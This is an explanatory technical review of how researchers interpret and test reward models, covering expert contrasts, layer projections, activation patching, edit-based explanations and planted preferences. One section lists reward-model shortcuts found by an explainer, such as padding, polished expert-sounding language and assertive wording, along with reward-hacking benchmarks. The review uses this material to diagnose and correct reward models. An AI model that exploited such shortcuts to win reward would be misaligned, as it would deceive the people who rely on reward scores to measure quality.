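The total score is 1.55 for A and 1.75 for B, so B wins by 0.2. Expert 1 scores A higher and has more than twice the routing weight of Expert 2. B still wins because Expert 2 scores it higher by a margin three times as large as Expert 1's margin for A.

An expert's contribution is informative only as a difference between the two responses, because each expert's scores include a free constant c(x). Adding 10 to both of Expert 1's scores would raise its contribution to each response by 7 and make it look dominant, but the differences would still be +0.7 and −0.9.

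The same example shows a gap between training and use. During training, the model combines probabilities, and the probability that A is better is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.53.

In that formula, no expert can add more to the probability than its routing weight. The final score instead combines score differences, which have no upper limit. It gives A a probability of σ(−0.2) = 0.45, so the winner differs between the two formulas. Routing weights therefore indicate an expert's influence during training better than its influence on the score an optimiser uses.

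### How faithful the contrasts are

Wang and colleagues apply the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to the sizes of the contrasts rather than to the routing weights. To describe an expert, they show GPT-5 the ten validation pairs with the largest contrasts and mark the response the expert favours in each, so the descriptions cover responses too. One expert trained on Reddit data favours answers to cooking questions that cite authoritative sources, and another favours blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies.

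The table gives two measures of faithfulness, computed on the pairs that rank highest for each expert, from the top 1% to the top 10%. Agreement is how often the expert and the full model prefer the same response. The removal flip rate is how often deleting the expert changes which response the full model prefers. The table also gives fidelity, here the rank correlation between a language model's judgements and the quantity used to select examples. All figures except fidelity are percentages.

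| Data | Method | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement | Removal flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700K | Routing weights | 84.4 | 0.26 | 87.9 | 0.6 |
| 700K | Contribution contrast | 83.6 | 0.36 | 97.4 | 1.3 |
| Reddit | Routing weights | 70.4 | 0.34 | 61.6 | 2.2 |
| Reddit | Contribution contrast | 68.6 | 0.42 | 92.9 | 7.2 |

Each row uses a model trained for its own method, so differences between rows reflect both the training and how examples were chosen. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by applying both selection rules to one model trained on Reddit data. Choosing pairs by contrast instead of routing weight raised agreement from 77.9% to 93.4%. The removal flip rate fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.9%.

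Agreement is high partly because each pair is sampled for having one large expert term, and a sum tends to have the same sign as its largest term. When Wang and colleagues removed all three extra terms from training, agreement reached 99.8%, even though the experts were nearly identical and removing one changed the winner in only 0.02% of pairs. They conclude that agreement alone does not make experts interpretable.

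Removal flips are the more demanding test, because deleting an expert changes the winner only if the other experts together score the other response higher. On preference-700K, the other 19 experts did so in only 1.3% of the pairs where the deleted expert's contrast was largest. A description of the expert may therefore explain part of the winning margin, but it rarely explains why one response won. Selecting pairs in which an expert's contrast outweighs all the others combined would show more directly which outcomes that expert determines.

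The flip rate is also unstable. On Reddit data, it was 6.6% with 5 experts, 0.06% with 10, 7.9% with 20 and 0.5% with 30. With a different base model, descriptions based on routing weights had the higher rate, at 9.7% versus 7.9%.

Five annotators rated the contrast-based examples and descriptions highest, but some descriptions are duplicates. On preference-700K, three of the 20 experts share the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". These experts may respond to different constraints that GPT-5 failed to distinguish, or the model may have split one preference into three. Wang and colleagues averaged their main results over five training runs but did not match individual experts between runs, so the results don't show whether the same three would appear again.

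## Testing whether an explanation matches the score

Researchers can test an explanation by deleting an expert and checking whether the other response now scores higher. They can also replace activations inside the network, edit the text it scores, or plant a known preference in the data and check whether a method detects it.

### Projecting layers onto the reward head

Nadaf's library reward-lens, the source of the 65-term split of a score, applies the head's weight vector w to intermediate stages of the network. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at the final token after layer ℓ, then

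lens score at layer ℓ = w · h_ℓ + b

is roughly the reward the model would give if the network stopped there. Component attribution is the 65-term split itself, with w applied to each block's own output.

Nadaf ran the lens on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. It attributed most of the reward signal to components very late in the network. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the term for the last MLP (a block that processes each token separately) was among the ten largest in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. For ArmoRM, the library uses a plain average of the 19 heads instead of the gate's weights, so the terms do not add up to the model's actual score.

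The terms also leave out a step just before the head, where the network divides h by a measure of its size, which differs between responses. Suppose w · h is 10 for response A and 12 for response B, and the sizes are 2 and 3. The terms favour B by 2 points, but the scores are 5 and 4, so A scores higher. Nadaf reports that the omission hardly affects the layer at which a preference forms, but it could affect the size of the terms.

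### Swapping activations between two responses

Attribution is calculated from a finished pass through the network, while activation patching changes the pass itself. Researchers run the network on two texts, copy one block's activations from the first run into the second, and let the remaining blocks run on the result. Copying from the rejected response into the preferred one tests whether the block is necessary for the high score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is enough to raise the low one.

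Nadaf compared attribution with the first kind of patching. Patching all 64 blocks takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 695 pairs would take two weeks per model on the single processor Nadaf used. The comparison covers only one pair for each of three qualities. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a block's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
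|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The averages therefore rest on three pairs per model, although they appear in the abstract right after the 695. Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, but each p-value is based on a sample of 64 blocks from one pair, so these results are not evidence about other pairs.

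The Skywork helpfulness pair also raises doubts about the patching. The last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but almost no patching effect, while the first MLP had a patching effect of 30.31 points. Nadaf argues that the network is redundant, so other paths compensate when a late block changes. That cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no block comes after it. If 5.60 is the difference between its contributions to the two responses, swapping its output at the final token should change the score by about that much, apart from the effect of the final division.

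A more likely cause is how the library aligns the two texts. It matches them token by token from the start and copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's final token keeps its own activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP then has no effect.

Poor alignment could also explain the very large effect of the first MLP, since each word receives activations computed for an unrelated word at the same position. Good and bad responses in the helpfulness pairs differed by an average of 6.4 points, so a change of 30 suggests that the patch put the network into a state that no real text produces.

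Attribution still cannot replace an intervention, but these six comparisons are weak evidence about how often the two disagree. The library includes a check for unnatural activations, which flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from ordinary ones is above 2. For normally distributed vectors with 4,096 entries, the typical distance is √4096 = 64, so this threshold would flag almost every activation.

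Some problems would remain even with better alignment. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that patching can miss a block if another does the same job, and recommends control patches with unrelated activations and tests on new families of prompts. A large effect also shows only where something happens, not what it is. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the altered prompt essentially defines the task. Two responses in a preference pair may differ in accuracy, length and tone, so an influential block could carry information about any of these.

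### Adding and removing named directions

reward-lens can also test named concepts. Nadaf collected pairs of texts that differed in one concept, such as agreement, and averaged the differences between their hidden states to get a direction v. Adding αv to Skywork's hidden state changed the score in a straight line, with a slope of 1.00 for agreement and 0.71 for hedging.

However, the library makes this change at the last layer by default, where it adds exactly α(w · v) to w · h. For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between v and w. The straight lines therefore follow from arithmetic, as does SARM's feature-rescaling result. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both raised the score by similar amounts, so at least one of those directions probably includes something other than the concept it is labeled with.

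Fein and colleagues removed directions for biases that they could vary in the text. Linear probes separated texts by length, expressed uncertainty or answer position, and in the best cases did so perfectly. After the intervention, the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was below 0.09 in absolute value in all five models. This comes closer to testing a named property, though rescoring one answer at two lengths would be more direct.

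Nadaf takes all the preference pairs from RewardBench and does not compare familiar data with shifted data. A block or direction that matters on RewardBench might matter less on other prompts.

### Editing the responses

Editing text avoids unnatural activations and can test an explanation that people can read. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the explainer, to describe why a reward model scored one response above another. Each description, which they call a mechanism, names one behaviour that an editor could add or remove. They test it with two edits, both written by another language model:

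- ADD puts the behaviour into the lower-scored response, which should raise its score.
- REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scored response, which should lower its score.

One prompt asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The higher-scored response works through several steps to get 24, and the other just gives 4. Both are wrong, since the answer is −1. The explainer generated the explanation "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process." Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. The explanation is correct, since the reward model prefers visible working here even when the working is wrong.

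The explainer first learned to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs. It then generated mechanisms for 4,000 pairs, which He and colleagues tested with edits. They used DPO to train the explainer to favour mechanisms that passed both tests over those that did not. The reward model stayed fixed throughout.

The table shows results on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The trained explainer is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and "feedback" means the training on edit results. For the last column, a language model receives a mechanism and both responses and picks the response that better fits the mechanism. The choice is correct if the reward model scored that response higher. All figures are percentages.

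| Reward model | Explainer | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
| | Before feedback | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 73.6 |
| | After feedback | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 91.6 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | GPT-4o | 49.8 | 44.3 | 35.0 | 79.2 |
| | Before feedback | 39.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 60.8 |
| | After feedback | 59.4 | 51.7 | 41.4 | 86.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 76.9 |
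| | Before feedback | 48.5 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 78.5 |
| | After feedback | 55.8 | 53.3 | 42.9 | 86.8 |

Feedback improved every figure, and the advantage over GPT-4o on RM-Mistral-7B persisted in three training runs. But more than half of the mechanisms still failed at least one test.

The figures also suggest what the explainer learned. Before any edit, a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and weaker or absent in the other. Most of the percentages are consistent with a denominator of 900, the number of mechanisms proposed, so mechanisms that fail this check apparently count as failures. Any mechanism that passed ADD must have passed the check first. Among the mechanisms that passed ADD, the share that also passed REMOVE barely changed with feedback, from 72% to 74% for FsfairX, 68% to 70% for Skywork and 78% to 77% for RM-Mistral.

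Feedback therefore seems to have taught the explainer mainly to name real differences between two responses, and taught it much less about which differences affect the score. The rise in the last column is consistent with this, because that test involves no edits.

### What an edit can hide

Any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small. An edit with no systematic effect would pass each test about half the time and, if the results were independent, both tests about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues do not report the pass rate for deliberately irrelevant mechanisms, which would give a better baseline.

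An edit can also change more than the behaviour it targets. For a prompt about how many legs a MacBook has, the lower-scored response gave the answer as four. The explainer's output was "Clarifies the context or analogy to avoid misunderstanding." Adding this behaviour to that response raised its score by 5.56, but removing it from the better response lowered the score by only 0.33. The added clarification may have corrected the false answer, in which case much of the gain came from accuracy.

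Two language models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. One of these models had also written the edits.

*RATE* (2024) accounts for the side effects of editing by rewriting a response twice. Suppose an editor adds a list to a response and also polishes its prose, and the score rises from 2.0 to 2.8. The editor then removes the list, and the score falls to 2.5. Both rewritten versions have polished prose, so the list accounts for the 0.3 difference between them, provided the second edit adds no further polish. He et al. instead compare each edit with the original, but requiring both tests gives some protection, since an editor that improved every text would fail REMOVE.

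### Whether the explainer finds hidden shortcuts

To look for shortcuts, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept mechanisms that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, then used GPT-5.5 to merge and filter them. Six remained:

- padding an answer with redundant text
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own context
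- adding related uses that nobody asked about
- using more assertive wording
- adding precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

The study doesn't show that unaided explanations would miss these. He and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the same search, and its mechanisms passed both tests almost as often for this reward model. The explainer also had help, because GPT-4o wrote its training examples from a prompt that lists unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts.

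The shortcuts still helped improve reward models. He and colleagues wrote them into rejected responses and retrained each reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control used the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows percentage accuracy on two benchmarks of reward-model biases.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Control | Shortcut data | JudgeBiasBench: original | Control | Shortcut data |
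|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

For the first two models, ordinary data produced most of the gain on RewardHackBench, but the shortcut data added 4 to 5 points more than the control did on JudgeBiasBench. Some of the shortcuts therefore seem to matter outside the pairs where the explainer found them. For Skywork, the difference from the control was under half a point.

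He and colleagues tested each mechanism in the explanations only by editing the pair that had prompted it. They did not check whether a mechanism predicts scores on other prompts or still holds on a dataset unlike the explainer's training data. The method can also miss any property that the explainer cannot put into words or an editor cannot isolate, such as a subtle mathematical error that affects every later step.

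### Recovering a planted reward

On real preference data, nobody knows the correct explanation. If a method finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the method may be too weak. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by planting a known explanation and checking whether the method finds it.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, did this in a 10 × 10 grid where an agent earned a reward for reaching a goal. They disguised the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by replacing it with

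r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. This change never affects which policy is best, much as adding c(x) never affects which response wins. Their algorithm looked for the simplest equivalent reward and largely recovered the original. But when they applied it to rewards learned from artificial preferences, the results stayed noisy. They concluded that the learned rewards contained real errors, and were more than disguised versions of the original.

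### Splitting shared and individual preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use planted answers to test a method for datasets that record who made each choice. User u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = h(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here h is the final hidden state of a frozen Skywork reward model, and each column of V is a possible reward direction. All users share the weights w̄, which give the shared direction Vw̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from those weights. The columns of V are not identifiable, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the complete directions.

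The preference loss depends only on the sum w̄ + δ_u, so it cannot determine how much of a preference is shared. Two penalties settle the split:

λ_pop |Vw̄|² + λ_δ × (average of |Vδ_u|² over users).

If c̄ is the average of all the users' directions, the penalty is smallest when

Vw̄ = λ_δ c̄ / (λ_pop + λ_δ).

With the tuned values, λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, the shared direction is 0.999c̄, so "shared" means averaged over users. If 60% of users want longer answers and 40% want shorter ones just as strongly, the shared direction favours longer answers.

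### How well the method finds planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. They all judged the same 1,200 responses. On new prompts, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own learned direction predicted 91.1%.

Identifying users was harder. In experiments that varied how much users differed, about half of the learned directions were closer to another user's planted direction than to the correct one. A direction can evidently predict choices well and still poorly describe what a particular user wants.

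For a more realistic test, they planted preferences in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. They removed any existing preference along one direction in the hidden states, then made half of the planted signal favour that direction and half oppose it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 53.9% without a planted signal to 82.7% with one.

But the planted signal was strong. It was half as long as a typical difference between two hidden states. If those differences pointed in random directions, any one direction would usually account for only about 1/64 of their length. The test shows that the method can find a large linear preference from this amount of data. It could still miss a weaker preference or one that depends on the prompt, such as a preference for short answers about code and long ones about history.

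### What it finds on real users

The method's individual directions showed no reliable benefit on the original PRISM data or on Community Alignment, another dataset with labels from individual users. On Community Alignment, setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average. Learning a new user's δ_u from five pairs lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and learning it from 50 pairs did not help either.

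In one split of the data, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices on PRISM and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 59.0% and 63.6% for Skywork's original head. Eldagla and colleagues tried to explain this direction by computing its cosine with directions for 11 concepts. Seven of the cosines were larger than random directions would give, but the largest was only 0.08.

The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the example texts. When Eldagla and colleagues had a second model write the examples for six of the concepts, the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so changing the model that wrote the examples could reverse the apparent preference.

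Cosines can be misleading even with reliable concept directions, because they ignore how much the hidden state varies in each direction. Suppose the hidden state has two independent entries with standard deviations of 100 and 1. The directions (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have a cosine of −0.98, but the first entry dominates both scores, so the scores have a correlation of +0.98. Something similar happened when Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction separately on two halves of the users. The scores were much more reproducible than the direction, with a correlation of 0.92 between the scores and an average cosine of only 0.37 between the directions.

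They also found a flaw in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning individual preferences. The code formatted rejected responses as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred ones as ordinary text. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%. The held-out pairs had the same formatting, so testing on them could not reveal that the model was relying on it.

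Eldagla and colleagues tested the shared direction on shifted data. The direction learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, 10.7 points below one learned on Community Alignment itself and 3.8 points below the original head. They tested only prediction and did not check whether the concept labels for one dataset's shared direction could predict preferences in the other.
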